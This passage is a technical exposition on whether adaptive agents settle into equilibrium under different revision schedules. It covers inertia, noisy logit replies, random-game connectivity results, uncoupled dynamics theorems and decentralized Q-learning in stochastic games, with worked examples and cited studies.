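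The example for bounded recall has two agents, each choosing between policies α and β. Agent 2 copies agent 1. Agent 1 chooses β if agent 2 has ever switched from α to β, and otherwise chooses α. Suppose agent 1 starts with β and agent 2 with α. If agent 1 revises first, it moves to α and both stay there. If agent 2 revises first, it moves to β, and agent 1 keeps β from then on because it has seen the switch. Seeing a switch can change agent 1's preferred policy at most once, so the pair settles under every fair schedule even though it has two limit states. Agent 1 needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the switch has occurred. The important limit is on how long an event can influence an agent, since even a small memory can preserve that influence forever.

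### The relation to the consensus problem

The proof method comes from a result about distributed computing. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson considered a group of processes that each start with 0 or 1 and exchange messages to agree on one of the starting values. They proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement if even one process might fail. A process that has heard nothing from another can't tell whether the other has crashed or is just slow. Their proof keeps the group in configurations from which it could still agree on either value. The proof of the theorem about reactions uses uncommitted histories in the same way.

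However, the obstacles differ, and neither theorem implies the other. In the model of Jaggard and colleagues, every agent eventually acts and every action is immediately visible. Agreement would be easy under these conditions if the agents could follow any protocol. One agent could wait to hear from all the others, then choose and announce a value for the rest to adopt. The agents fail to settle because they use simple rules that react to recent play.

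The format ring has an equally simple remedy. If agent 1's team commits to keeping t whatever happens, agent 2 adopts t the next time it revises, and agent 3 adopts it at its next revision after that, so the ring settles at ttt under every fair schedule. The team has to accept a payoff of −1 until agent 3 adopts t, which a better-reply rule would not allow.

### Games that settle under every schedule

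Some games settle no matter how the agents' revisions overlap. One such class is games in which repeatedly removing never-best replies leaves a single profile, as in the contest to name two-thirds of the average. *Imperfect best-response mechanisms* (Ferraioli and Penna, 2012) builds on a proof of this by Noam Nisan and colleagues. An agent that gives a best reply avoids the never-best policies, whatever profile it is replying to. Agents therefore abandon these policies round by round until only the equilibrium remains, whether they revise one at a time or together.

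In *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync*, Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues ask when this condition is also necessary. In their main model, agents learn of one another's changes through messages, which arrive in order but can take arbitrarily long. Each agent chooses a best reply to the latest policies it has heard about. If best replies are unique and there are either two agents or two policies per agent, the agents are certain to settle exactly when removing never-best replies leaves one profile.

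Their proof for two policies, 0 and 1, shows how delayed messages can keep agents from settling. Suppose that each policy is a best reply for each agent to some combination of the others' policies, that the only equilibrium is for all agents to use 1, and that the agents all start at 0 and reach it. Each agent has then used both policies, so a schedule that delays some messages can leave an agent with an outdated picture of the others in which 0 is its best reply. The schedule can do this to one agent after another until all are back at 0, and then repeat the process.

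The result relies on such delays. If every change is visible at once, some games in which the removal leaves several profiles also settle under every schedule. Jaggard and colleagues prove that checking whether a game does so can require $n$ agents to exchange a number of bits that grows in proportion to $2^n$, even if each agent has only two policies and unique best replies. In their construction, agents 3 to $n$ move through a long loop of profiles, but only while agents 1 and 2 both play 0. Agents 1 and 2 each have a private list of places on the loop, and they can revise and return to 0 together only at a place on both lists. Play can therefore continue forever only if the lists overlap, and two parties with exponentially long lists can't determine whether they overlap without exchanging an exponential amount of information.

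Deciding whether the agents settle is hard even when they have a compact description. If Boolean circuits describe their reactions, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and Engelberg and colleagues show that this is true even for unique best replies. An operator therefore can't expect every safe system to have a short proof of safety. With message delays, the general problem is undecidable even for eleven agents, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The queues of undelivered messages can grow without limit and serve as a computer's memory, which makes predicting whether the agents settle as hard as predicting whether a program halts.

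Games that settle under every schedule can also be sensitive to mistakes. Ferraioli and Penna describe $n$ agents in a line, where each wants to play 1 if all the agents before it do, and 0 otherwise. Without mistakes, everyone ends up at 1 under any fair schedule. But if four agents move in the repeating order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, a later agent always moves between two turns of any of the first three. If one of those three plays 0 by mistake, a later agent plays 0 in response before the mistake can be corrected, and the error travels to the end of the line.

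When twenty agents revise in the corresponding order, they have only about a 10 per cent chance of being in equilibrium at any given time if they play 0 when they should play 1 in about one revision in 58,000 and almost never make the opposite mistake. The authors also prove that the agents reach equilibrium with high probability if mistakes are rare enough relative to how long agents wait for their turns.

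### Inertia

The theorem about two equilibria proves that a bad schedule exists, but not that one is likely to occur. In the format ring, a bad schedule requires the two willing agents to revise at the same step or in the wrong order every time. Teams that don't coordinate their release dates would produce such a schedule only by accident.

Inertia makes such accidents temporary. An agent has inertia if there is some chance that it keeps its present policy even though it could improve. Suppose that at each step every willing agent revises with probability $p$, independently of the others, where $p$ is greater than 0 and less than 1. Any particular willing agent then has a chance of at least

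$$p(1-p)^{n-1}$$

of being the only one to revise. Simultaneous revision is still possible, but so is every one-at-a-time path.

If the game is weakly acyclic under best replies, and agents with several best replies give each of them some chance, the agents therefore reach an equilibrium with probability 1, for the same reason as agents that revise one at a time in random order. They then stay there, because no agent is willing to move. Several learning algorithms include inertia to help them converge in this way. Engelberg and colleagues also link random revision to weak acyclicity. They state the link for any positive revision probabilities, but it fails when those probabilities are all 1, since all agents then move together. They show that deciding whether random revision is certain to settle is PSPACE-complete.

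The format ring allows an exact calculation. At every mixed profile, two agents are willing to move, and one of them would settle the ring. The ring settles if that agent revises and the other doesn't, which has probability $p(1-p)$. Otherwise the profile stays mixed and the next step offers the same chance, so the expected number of steps is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

For three agents on one server, the corresponding chance is $3p(1-p)$, because they settle unless all of them move or all stay.

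| Chance that a willing agent revises | Expected steps, format ring | Expected steps, servers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 33.7 |
| 1 | never | never |

The ring settles slowly if agents revise too eagerly, because they keep moving at the same time, or too rarely, because in most steps nobody moves. Even a 1 per cent chance of holding back is enough for the guarantee, though the ring then takes about 101 steps on average to settle. Inertia doesn't change the odds of reaching each equilibrium. When both willing agents move, or neither does, the number of agents using t stays the same, so it changes only in steps where one agent moves. From t00, the ring still ends at 000 with probability 2/3 and at ttt with probability 1/3, as it does when a coin toss picks one agent to move.

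### Large groups need more restraint

A value of $p$ that works well for three agents can work badly for a hundred. Suppose a hundred agents share two servers, each server's delay equals its number of users, and each agent that could gain by switching does so with probability 1/2. When one server has about 67 agents, all of them could gain by switching, and about 33 do. The other server then has about 67, and the imbalance reverses at every step. The agents settle only at an even split, which would require 17 of the 67 to leave rather than 33. If each switched with probability 1/100 instead, a hundred agents starting on one server would typically settle within about 70 steps.

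Penna and Viennot (2016) analyse this trade-off in *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*. Their simplest case is a network of agents that each choose black or white and earn 1 for every neighbour with the same colour. The number of links between agents of different colours is a potential, and it falls whenever one agent makes an improving move. If two neighbours with different colours both revise at every step, they swap colours forever.

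Let $\Delta$ be the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. Penna and Viennot prove that if every willing agent moves with probability $p$ below $(1-\varepsilon)/\Delta$, the expected time to settle is at most proportional to $m_0/(p\varepsilon)$, where $m_0$ is the number of mismatched links at the start. A willing agent that moves alone removes at least one mismatch. The calculation goes wrong only when it moves together with a willing neighbour of the other colour, because their link then remains mismatched. An agent has at most $\Delta$ such neighbours, so the expected number of mismatches changes in each step by at most

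$$-p\,(1-p\Delta)$$

for every willing agent. This is negative as long as $p$ is below $1/\Delta$. The potential no longer falls at every step, but it falls on average, which is enough.

A constant probability of revising can make settling extremely slow in a dense network. Take two groups of $n$ agents, with every agent linked to all those in the other group. Suppose a fraction $1/(2-p)$ of the first group is white and the same fraction of the second is black. With $p = 1/2$ the fraction is two-thirds, as in the example of the hundred agents. Everyone in these majorities wants to switch. After a share $p$ of them have switched, the first group is two-thirds black and the second two-thirds white. In a large group, random fluctuations are too small to upset this pattern, and the expected time to settle grows exponentially with $n$. Inertia still guarantees that the agents settle eventually,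 but perhaps not in any realistic time.

Agents can settle faster if they announce their intentions. In one version, each agent that wants to switch tells its neighbours, then switches with a probability inversely proportional to the number of neighbours in conflict with it that also want to switch. An agent whose neighbours are all content can then move quickly. Penna and Viennot construct networks of $n$ agents in which this reduces the time from order $n^{3/2}$ to order $n$. Their upper bounds extend to other networks in which each link is a two-agent game with an exact potential, but not to the format ring, which has no potential.

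### Noisy replies

Real agents don't always choose the best policy, especially when the differences are small. A common model of this is the logit reply, in which an agent chooses each policy with a probability that rises with its payoff:

$$\Pr(\text{agent } i \text{ chooses } s_i) = \frac{e^{\beta u_i(s_i,\, s_{-i})}}{\sum_{s_i'} e^{\beta u_i(s_i',\, s_{-i})}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the choice is purely random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a best reply. Agents that reply this way never settle completely, because every policy always has some chance of being chosen. We therefore ask how much time they spend at each profile in the long run.

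*Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) compares revision by one random agent at each step with revision by all agents at once. When one agent revises at a time in a game with an exact potential $\phi$, the long-run probability of a profile is proportional to $e^{\beta\phi}$, where $\beta$ rises as the noise falls. Profiles with a higher potential are therefore more likely, and this effect strengthens as the noise decreases.

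Simultaneous revision can remove this advantage entirely. Suppose two agents each choose one of two formats, and they care only about matching. Set $\beta$ so that an agent picks the worse reply 1 per cent of the time. Their formats then match 99 per cent of the time if they revise one at a time, but only half the time if they revise together. When they revise together from a matched profile, both usually stay, but from a mismatched one both usually switch, which gives the opposite mismatch. Matching and mismatching are therefore equally persistent, and all four profiles are equally likely in the long run, however small the noise.

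Some long-run averages are the same under both patterns. In this example, each format is used by one agent on average either way. Auletta and colleagues prove that such averages agree whenever the game consists of two-agent potential games on the links of a network that splits into two groups, with links only between the groups. An operator who looked only at these averages could not distinguish a pair that almost always matched from a pair that matched half the time.

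The revision pattern matters less if each agent has a policy that is best whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by confessing, although both would prefer that neither did. Under both revision patterns, play concentrates on mutual confession as the noise decreases.

### Small steps instead of chance

When policies are numbers, such as prices or quantities, agents can also avoid overreacting together by moving only part of the way to their best reply. *Interbank Lending Games* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies one such case, in which banks divide their spare cash among borrowers. The more cash a borrower receives relative to its demand, the lower the interest rate it pays. The game has an exact potential with a single peak, and its only equilibrium is at that peak.

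Best replies provably approach the equilibrium if one bank revises at a time, whether that is the bank with the most to gain or one picked at random. This also holds if each bank moves only a fixed fraction of the way to its best reply. When all banks revise at the same time, convergence is proven for a more cautious rule, under which every bank takes a small step in the direction that raises its own income fastest. That result doesn't extend to full best replies.

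A simple case of their model shows why. Suppose three banks with ample cash lend to one borrower that wants 100. A bank's best reply is to lend half of whatever demand the others leave unmet. If nobody is lending, each bank's best reply is 50. When all three lend 50, any two of them cover the demand, so each bank's best reply is to lend nothing. Banks that start at 0 and revise together therefore alternate between 0 and 50 forever, although the equilibrium is for each to lend 25. If each moves halfway to its best reply, they go from 0 to 25 in one step and stay there. With $m$ such banks, simultaneous revision approaches the equilibrium if each moves less than $4/(m+1)$ of the way to its best reply, at least from starting points near the equilibrium, so banks in larger groups again have to take smaller steps.

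## How often each order settles, across all games

In the format ring, a fixed cyclic order leads to equilibrium in one direction but can loop forever in the other, while a random order always settles eventually. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) compares the two orders across randomly drawn games, measuring how often each reaches an equilibrium when agents give best replies one at a time. With three or more agents, these frequencies differ about as much as possible.

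### Drawing a game at random

The method draws each agent's payoff at each profile independently from a continuous distribution. Ties therefore have probability zero, and each agent has exactly one best reply to any combination of the others' policies. It doesn't matter which continuous distribution is used, because best replies depend only on how an agent ranks its policies. Each of an agent's policies is equally likely to be the best reply to a given combination, so every possible pattern of best replies is equally likely, and the results describe a share of "all games" in that sense.

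Suppose $n$ agents have two policies each. A given profile is an equilibrium if every agent's policy is its best reply, which has probability $1/2^n$. There are $2^n$ profiles, so a game has one equilibrium on average. The average is the same for any other number of policies, but some games have several equilibria and others have none. In large games, the chance of exactly $z$ equilibria approaches $e^{-1}/z!$, so about 37 per cent have no equilibrium, 37 per cent have one and 26 per cent have more. Agents cannot settle in a game without an equilibrium, whatever the order of revision, so the highest possible success rate in large games is $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent.

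### Fixed cyclic order

Let $q$ be the number of profiles divided by the largest number of policies that any agent has. Every agent can face at least $q$ different combinations of the others' policies. For more than two agents, Heinrich and colleagues prove that the chance of reaching an equilibrium in a fixed cyclic order lies between these bounds:

$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{q}} \;\le\; \Pr(\text{the agents settle}) \;\le\; \frac{6n\sqrt{\log q}}{\sqrt{q}}.$$

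Both bounds go to zero as the number of agents grows, or as the number of policies grows for at least two agents.

The proof compares how soon the agents repeat themselves with how soon they find an equilibrium. If an agent faces a combination of policies that it faced on an earlier turn, it makes the same reply as before, so the next agent also faces a combination it has seen, and so on. Unless they have already settled, the agents then loop forever under a fixed order. A repeat is likely within about $\sqrt{q}$ rounds, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Each turn before then has at most a $1/q$ chance of producing an equilibrium, because an equilibrium requires that no other agent can gain by switching policy.

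With 30 agents and two policies each, $q$ is $2^{29}$, or about 537 million. A repeat is likely within about 23,000 rounds, or 700,000 turns, so the chance of finding an equilibrium first is around 0.1 per cent at most. The proven bounds on this chance are wider than the rough estimate, running from about 0.0002 per cent to 3.5 per cent. Even the upper bound is far below the 63 per cent of games that have an equilibrium.

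The upper bound is no use for small groups, because with two policies per agent it exceeds 100 per cent for up to 18 agents. So Heinrich and colleagues simulated smaller games, drawing 10 batches of 1,000 for each combination of number of agents and number of policies. Under the fixed cyclic order, the share of games that settled fell steadily as they added agents or policies. The share depended mainly on $q$, as the theorem predicts for large games.

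### Random order

If the next agent to revise is always chosen at random, the agents can leave a loop whenever an agent outside it wants to move. Heinrich and colleagues cite a theorem by Amiet, Collevecchio, Scarsini and Zhong for games in which each agent has two policies. It shows that if an equilibrium exists, the chance that random-order best replies reach one approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. In the simulations, the same appeared to hold for agents with more policies. With three or more agents, the share of games that settled soon levelled off near 63 per cent.

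Heinrich and colleagues also tried orders between these two extremes. They drew a random list of turns in which each agent appeared at least once, and repeated the list forever. If every agent appears exactly once, this is a fixed cyclic order, and as the list gets longer it approaches a random order. In simulations with three agents, longer lists reached equilibrium more often, but took more turns on average when they did. This may be partly because longer lists also reach equilibrium in harder games, where shorter lists never do.

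Durand and Gaujal proved that a fixed cyclic order reaches equilibrium in fewer turns on average than any other order in random potential games, where agents settle whatever the order of updates. So an operator who knows that a game has a potential has a reason to make agents take turns in a cycle, but doing so in an unfamiliar game risks an endless loop.

### Two agents

Since two best-replying agents can only alternate, both orders lead through the same profiles and succeed equally often, but a random order takes about twice as long. If both agents have $m$ policies, the chance of reaching an equilibrium is approximately

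$$\sqrt{\pi/m}$$

for large $m$. This is about 18 per cent with 100 policies each and 2 per cent with 10,000. The agents usually find out quickly, since they are likely to have reached either an equilibrium or a loop within about $\sqrt{2m}$ turns, or 14 turns with 100 policies.

Two agents settle much more often if they accept any better reply instead of only the best one. Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza proved that better replies reach an equilibrium, if there is one, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of policies grows. As in Apt and Simon's three-by-three game, a reply with a smaller gain can take the agents out of a loop that they would never leave by using best replies.

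### Many loops but few traps

In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) explain why random revision succeeds so often. They call a game connected if it has an equilibrium and best replies can lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every equilibrium. This is stronger than weak acyclicity, which requires only that best replies can lead from each profile to some equilibrium. The format ring is connected because best replies can lead from each of the six mixed profiles to both 000 and ttt.

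Their main theorem concerns games with many agents and relatively few policies. For some constants $c$ and $\delta$ greater than 0, if no agent has more than $\delta\sqrt{n/\log n}$ policies, then among games without ties that have an equilibrium, the share that are connected is at least

$$1 - e^{-cn}.$$

Games without best-reply loops are extremely rare by comparison. Their share is at most $e^{-cn2^n}$ for some positive constant $c$. Potential games have no such loops, so they are at least as rare.

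Most games can have loops and still let agents settle, as in the case of ten agents with two policies each. If eight of the agents keep their policies fixed, the other two play a game with four profiles, and their best replies form a loop with probability 1/8. There are 45 ways to choose the two agents and 256 ways to fix the other agents' policies, so a game contains 1,440 of these loops on average. Almost every game has at least one, since even for agents 1 and 2 alone, the chance that none of the 256 cases is a loop is $(7/8)^{256}$, about 1 in 700 trillion.

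But a loop traps the agents only if no other agent wants to move. All eight of the others would have to be content at all four profiles, which has probability $1/2^{32}$. Even with 1,440 loops, the chance that any of them is a trap is about 1 in 3 million.

To rule out larger traps, Johnston and colleagues consider typical profiles, at which about the expected number of agents are playing their best reply. In the ten-agent case, about five agents are playing their best reply at such a profile and the other five would switch, so many moves lead into it and many lead out. With many agents, it is almost certain that every typical profile can be reached from every other. The proof then shows that unusual profiles with a move leading out almost certainly lead to a typical profile, and that the equilibria can almost certainly be reached from a typical profile.

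Random-order best replies and simultaneous best replies with inertia therefore both settle with probability 1 in all but an exponentially small share of these games. The theorem extends the result of Amiet and his co-authors, which covered a single starting profile, to agents with more than two policies and to all starting profiles at once.

In a connected game, a scheduler that controls the order of best replies can steer the agents from any profile that isn't an equilibrium to any equilibrium. It may be unable to reach some equilibria if the game is only weakly acyclic.

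### Many policies and few agents

An agent that can run any prompt has an enormous number of policies, so the assumption of few policies may not hold for language models. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) covers this case and gives debates between AI models as an example. Among games with an equilibrium, the share that are connected approaches a limit below 100 per cent as the number of policies grows. The limit is zero with two agents, about 98.7 per cent with three and about 99.998 per cent with four.

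These figures come from tracing best replies backwards from an equilibrium. With three agents, any of the three could make the last move, so three groups of profiles lead directly to the equilibrium. The profiles in each group differ only in the mover's policy. If each agent has $k$ policies, a group contains $k-1$ profiles apart from the equilibrium. In each of these profiles, each of the other two agents is playing a best reply with probability $1/k$. On average, about two further groups therefore lead into each group, about two more lead into each of those, and so on.

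This chain of predecessors usually grows until it covers much of the game, but it can die out early by chance. The probability of dying out is about 0.203 for one group, so for all three it is $0.203^3$, or 0.8 per cent. If all three die out, the agents can reach the equilibrium from only a tiny part of the game. With two agents, each group has only about one further group leading into it, which is too few to keep the chain from eventually dying out. Pairs of best-replying agents with many policies therefore rarely find an equilibrium.

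Agents can still settle in a game that isn't connected, because they may be able to reach one equilibrium even if they can't reach another. For three agents with very many policies, the theorem implies that about 0.5 per cent of games with an equilibrium have none that can be reached from most profiles. Random-order best replies therefore settle in about 99.5 per cent of these games, slightly less than the 100 per cent that Heinrich and colleagues conjectured. As the number of agents grows, the connected share approaches 100 per cent, however many policies they have.

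### What no simple rule can do in every game

These results may seem to conflict with two theorems by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. Both concern uncoupled rules, under which an agent's revisions may depend on its own payoffs and the other agents' actions, but not on the others' payoffs. Agents from different firms would normally have to use uncoupled rules, since a firm can often observe a rival's behaviour without knowing the rival's objective.

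In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) consider agents that adjust continuously, following smooth, deterministic rules that depend on the current state but not on earlier ones. They prove that no such rule converges to equilibrium in every game if it is uncoupled, meaning that each agent adjusts without using the other agents' payoffs. This holds even among games with exactly one equilibrium, which may be mixed. The theorem doesn't assume that agents try to improve their own payoffs, and convergence fails because they lack information about one another's.

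The other theorem is closer to the setting of better-reply revision. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) let agents revise at random in discrete steps and require only that the agents reach a pure equilibrium if one exists. They prove that no uncoupled rule can guarantee this with probability 1 in every game if agents respond only to the current profile and their rule doesn't change over time.

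The proof begins with an agent that is already playing its best reply. The agent doesn't know the others' payoffs, which could make the current profile the game's only equilibrium. To work in that game too, a rule must have the agent keep its current action. So under any successful rule, only agents that aren't playing a best reply can move.

Hart and Mas-Colell then construct a game in which this restriction makes the equilibrium unreachable. Three agents each choose α, β or γ. If nobody chooses γ, an agent gets 4 for differing from its predecessor and 0 for matching it. If exactly one agent chooses γ, it gets 1, and the other two get 3 each if they differ and 2 each if they match. If exactly two choose γ, everyone gets 0. If all three choose γ, everyone gets 6, and this outcome is the only pure equilibrium.

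Suppose the agents start at (α, β, α). Agents 2 and 3 differ from their predecessors and have their best possible payoff given the others' policies, so only agent 1 may move. If it switches to β, another agent becomes the only one that may move. If it switches to γ, the other two still differ from each other and still have their best possible payoff, so agent 1 remains the only one that may move. Two agents can therefore never be at γ together, and the three never reach the equilibrium.

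In *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014) determined exactly which sizes of game the 2006 result covers. If best replies are unique, a rule that uses only the current profile can work in all games with two agents, and in all games with three agents if one of them has two policies. For every larger size, no single rule of this kind works in all games. If ties are possible, such a rule can work in all games of a given size only when there are two agents and at least one has two policies.

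Agents can overcome this obstacle with slightly more memory. Under a rule from Hart and Mas-Colell, agents that remember only the last two profiles eventually settle in every game with a pure equilibrium. If the two profiles are identical and an agent is playing a best reply, it keeps its policy. Otherwise it chooses a policy at random. Once the agents happen to play the same equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. This can take an extremely long time, about $10^{18}$ periods on average with 30 agents, two policies each and one equilibrium.

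Additional memory can also help agents approach mixed equilibria, the subject of the 2003 result. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) give agents extra internal variables, such as forecasts. They show that if an isolated equilibrium gives every policy a positive probability and meets a technical regularity condition, some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to it from nearby starting points. But they also construct pairs of games for which no single rule converges to such an equilibrium in both games.

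Johnston and colleagues study best replies with inertia, which meet all the restrictions of Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 theorem. They are uncoupled, use only the current profile and follow the same rule at all dates. The theorem implies that agents updating this way must fail to settle in some games that have an equilibrium. The connectivity theorem shows that, when there are many agents with few policies each, such games are an exponentially small share of all games with an equilibrium. In the three-agent example, the failure depends on a set of profiles at which only one agent ever wants to move. With many agents, such profiles are rare, and two of them are very unlikely to be one move apart.

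### Real payoffs are not random draws

The main objection to these results is that real agents' payoffs are neither random nor independent. Two sellers that compete for the same customers have opposed interests, while agents that work for the same firm may have almost identical ones. For two agents, *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* gives formulas that show how much this matters. With ten policies each, they imply the following averages:

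| Relation between the two agents' payoffs | Average number of equilibria |
|---|---|
| Opposite (one's gain is the other's loss) | 0.0001 |
| Independent | 1 |
| Symmetric (swapping policies swaps payoffs) | 1.9 |
| Identical | 5.3 |

Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, study the range between independent and identical payoffs. At each profile, the two agents have the same payoff with probability $p$ and independent payoffs otherwise. If each has $K$ policies, the average number of equilibria is

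$$p\,\frac{K^2}{2K-1} + (1-p).$$

With 100 policies each, it rises from 1 to about 5.9 when $p$ is 0.1.

They prove that for any fixed $p$ above zero, the chance that alternating best replies reach an equilibrium approaches 1 as the number of policies grows, whereas with fully independent payoffs it goes to zero. The difference is smaller in games of moderate size. If $p$ is only 0.01, a game with 100 policies per agent has about 1.5 equilibria on average, not many more than with independent payoffs.

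Correlation has a similar effect on the number of equilibria in larger groups. Mimun and colleagues cite a result by Rinott and Scarsini for games in which the agents' payoffs at the same profile are correlated. As the number of agents or policies grows, the number of equilibria increases without limit if the correlation is positive and goes to zero if it is negative. The 63 per cent figure therefore applies only to independent payoffs. When agents' interests conflict, most games may have no equilibrium, and then a random order is no better than a fixed one.

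Ties matter too, since many changes to an agent don't affect its payoff. Amiet and his co-authors studied agents with two policies each and some chance of a tie, where both policies give the agent the same payoff. If that chance is above zero, the number of equilibria grows without limit as agents are added. The behaviour of best replies changes abruptly when the chance of a tie passes one half.

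These models still draw the payoffs at different profiles separately, so they relax independence only in part. In a real system, payoffs at similar profiles are usually related. In a congestion game, for instance, the same delay function determines an agent's payoff at every profile. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that potential games are important despite being very rare by their count. Their theorem also applies within any class that makes up at least a fixed share of all games with an equilibrium, such as games with exactly two equilibria, but it doesn't establish how common connected games are within a vanishingly rare class. Johnston and colleagues suggest studying games in which agents care only about their neighbours, or only about how many others choose each policy.

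The random-game results therefore don't give the probability that a particular group of AI agents will settle. They are better evidence for comparing the two orders. A fixed cyclic order can fail to settle even in a game with many paths to equilibrium, because each agent's turn may never come at a moment when its move would follow one of them.

### How long settling takes

In a connected game, agents revising in random order will eventually reach an equilibrium, but they may not do so within a useful time. Johnston and colleagues leave open how long it takes, though they expect the time to be exponentially long for best replies with inertia.

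A rough calculation for random order supports the same conclusion. Suppose $n$ agents have two policies each and the game has one equilibrium. When an agent switches to its best reply, the new profile is an equilibrium only if the other $n-1$ agents are also playing their best replies, and the chance of that is about $1/2^{n-1}$. Agents change policy on only about half their turns, because on the rest they already have their best reply, so reaching the equilibrium takes around $2^n$ turns. Ten agents would need about 1,000 turns, which is three weeks if each agent gets a turn every five hours on average. Thirty agents would need about a billion turns, or 20,000 years at the same rate.

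*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that no uncoupled rule avoids such delays in every game. With $n$ agents and two policies each, every uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in $n$ in some games, though the slow games can differ from rule to rule. This holds even if the agents can randomise and need only come close to an equilibrium.

Agents can settle much faster in games with more structure, such as some congestion games, but they don't always. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) studies networks in which each agent chooses how much to contribute to a shared good. If agents start close to a stable equilibrium and make best replies in random order, they approach it exponentially fast. But the rate depends on how strongly neighbours' contributions affect one another, and convergence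 becomes arbitrarily slow as this influence nears a threshold set by the network.

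## Agents that must learn their payoffs by trial

The results so far assume that an agent can tell which of its policies would give a higher payoff. A deployed agent usually has to learn this by trying them, and the other agents may change meanwhile. Suppose that agent 2 in the format ring tries format t over a period in which agent 1 uses t half the time. Agent 2's average payoff from t is then 0, the same as from the default format, even though t yields 1 at some moments and −1 at others, and never 0.

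In Q-learning, a standard method, an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. A single agent in a fixed environment will learn the best policy this way if it tries everything often enough. When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment changes as the others learn, a problem called non-stationarity. Arslan and Yüksel (2015) point out in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* that the agents can then oscillate persistently, even in coordination games. They changed the method so that the agents reach equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game, including games in which the agents' actions alter a shared environment.

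### Games with a shared state

A stochastic game models such an environment. The agents act over many rounds, and all of them see the current state. Their actions determine their payoffs in that round and also the probabilities of the next state. A policy is now a rule that gives an action for each state. Agent $i$ wants to maximise its expected total payoff from any starting state $x$,

$$V_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \beta^t\, r_i(x_t, a_t)\;\middle|\; x_0 = x\right],$$

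where $r_i(x_t, a_t)$ is its payoff in round $t$ when the agents take actions $a_t$ in state $x_t$. The discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, gives later payoffs less weight.

Arslan and Yüksel's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a shared signal. In each round, each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. The state is this signal, good or bad, which indicates with 70 per cent accuracy whether both cooperated in the previous round. Each agent has four policies, since it can cooperate or defect after each signal.

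If the agents are patient enough, the game has two equilibria, one where both always defect and another where both cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. An agent that defects after a good signal gains 1 in that round but raises the chance of a bad signal in the next round from 30 to 70 per cent.

The earlier definitions still apply when policies replace single actions. A best reply must be the best policy from every starting state, and switching to it counts as an improvement if the agent gains from at least one starting state. A stochastic game is weakly acyclic for best replies if every policy profile has a path of such switches to an equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma with a signal has this property, as does every game in which all agents have the same payoffs and discount factor. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of states, and an agent with two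 actions in each of ten states has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, policies.

### Learning in phases

Arslan and Yüksel's agents don't observe one another's actions or payoffs, and they don't even need to know that other agents exist. They divide time into long phases, which begin and end at the same moments for all of them. In each phase, every agent does the following:

1. It keeps one baseline policy throughout. In each round it follows this policy with probability $1-\rho$, and otherwise picks an action at random.
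2. After each round, it updates its estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and acting optimally afterwards. If it received payoff $r$ and the next state is $x'$, the new estimate is
$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\left[r + \beta \max_{a'} Q(x',a')\right],$$
where the step size $\alpha$ shrinks as the agent tries that action in that state more often.
3. At the end of the phase, it lists every policy whose action in each state has an estimated value within a small tolerance of the best. If its baseline policy is on the list, it keeps it.
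4. If not, it still keeps the baseline policy with some fixed probability. Otherwise it switches to a policy from the list, chosen at random.

The phases solve the problem of non-stationarity because no agent changes its baseline policy during a phase. Each agent therefore faces a fixed environment, in which ordinary Q-learning works. The schedule lets every agent revise its policy at the end of each phase. The inertia is the chance that an agent keeps an inferior policy in the fourth step. If the estimates are accurate, the process is the same as best replies with inertia, with one revision step per phase.

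The convergence theorem requires a game that is weakly acyclic for best replies and in which some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other. The tolerance and the exploration rate $\rho$ must be above zero but small enough for the game. Then, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, if all phases exceed a certain length, the agents are in equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in every sufficiently late phase. If the phases keep getting longer, this probability approaches 1. If they lengthen fast enough, the agents settle permanently with probability 1.

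With phases of fixed length, the agents can leave an equilibrium again, because an unlucky series of observations can make a worse policy look better. The proof compares how often this happens with how quickly they return. Suppose that every profile is at most $L$ best replies from an equilibrium. Let $p$ be the smallest chance of reaching one within $L$ phases when all estimates are accurate, and let $e$ be the chance that some estimate goes wrong in that time. In the long run, the probability of being in equilibrium is at least about

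$$\frac{(1-e)\,p}{e + (1-e)\,p}.$$

If $e$ is 1 per cent and $p$ is 1/4, as in the format ring when willing agents move half the time, the guarantee is 96 per cent. If $e$ stays the same but $p$ is 1/512, the guarantee falls to 16 per cent. Agents that take longer to find an equilibrium therefore need more accurate estimates for the same guarantee.

Arslan and Yüksel tested the method on the prisoner's dilemma with a signal. Each agent explored in 10 per cent of rounds and had an inertia of one half. They ran 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 starting profiles, alongside a second process in which the agents knew their exact best replies.

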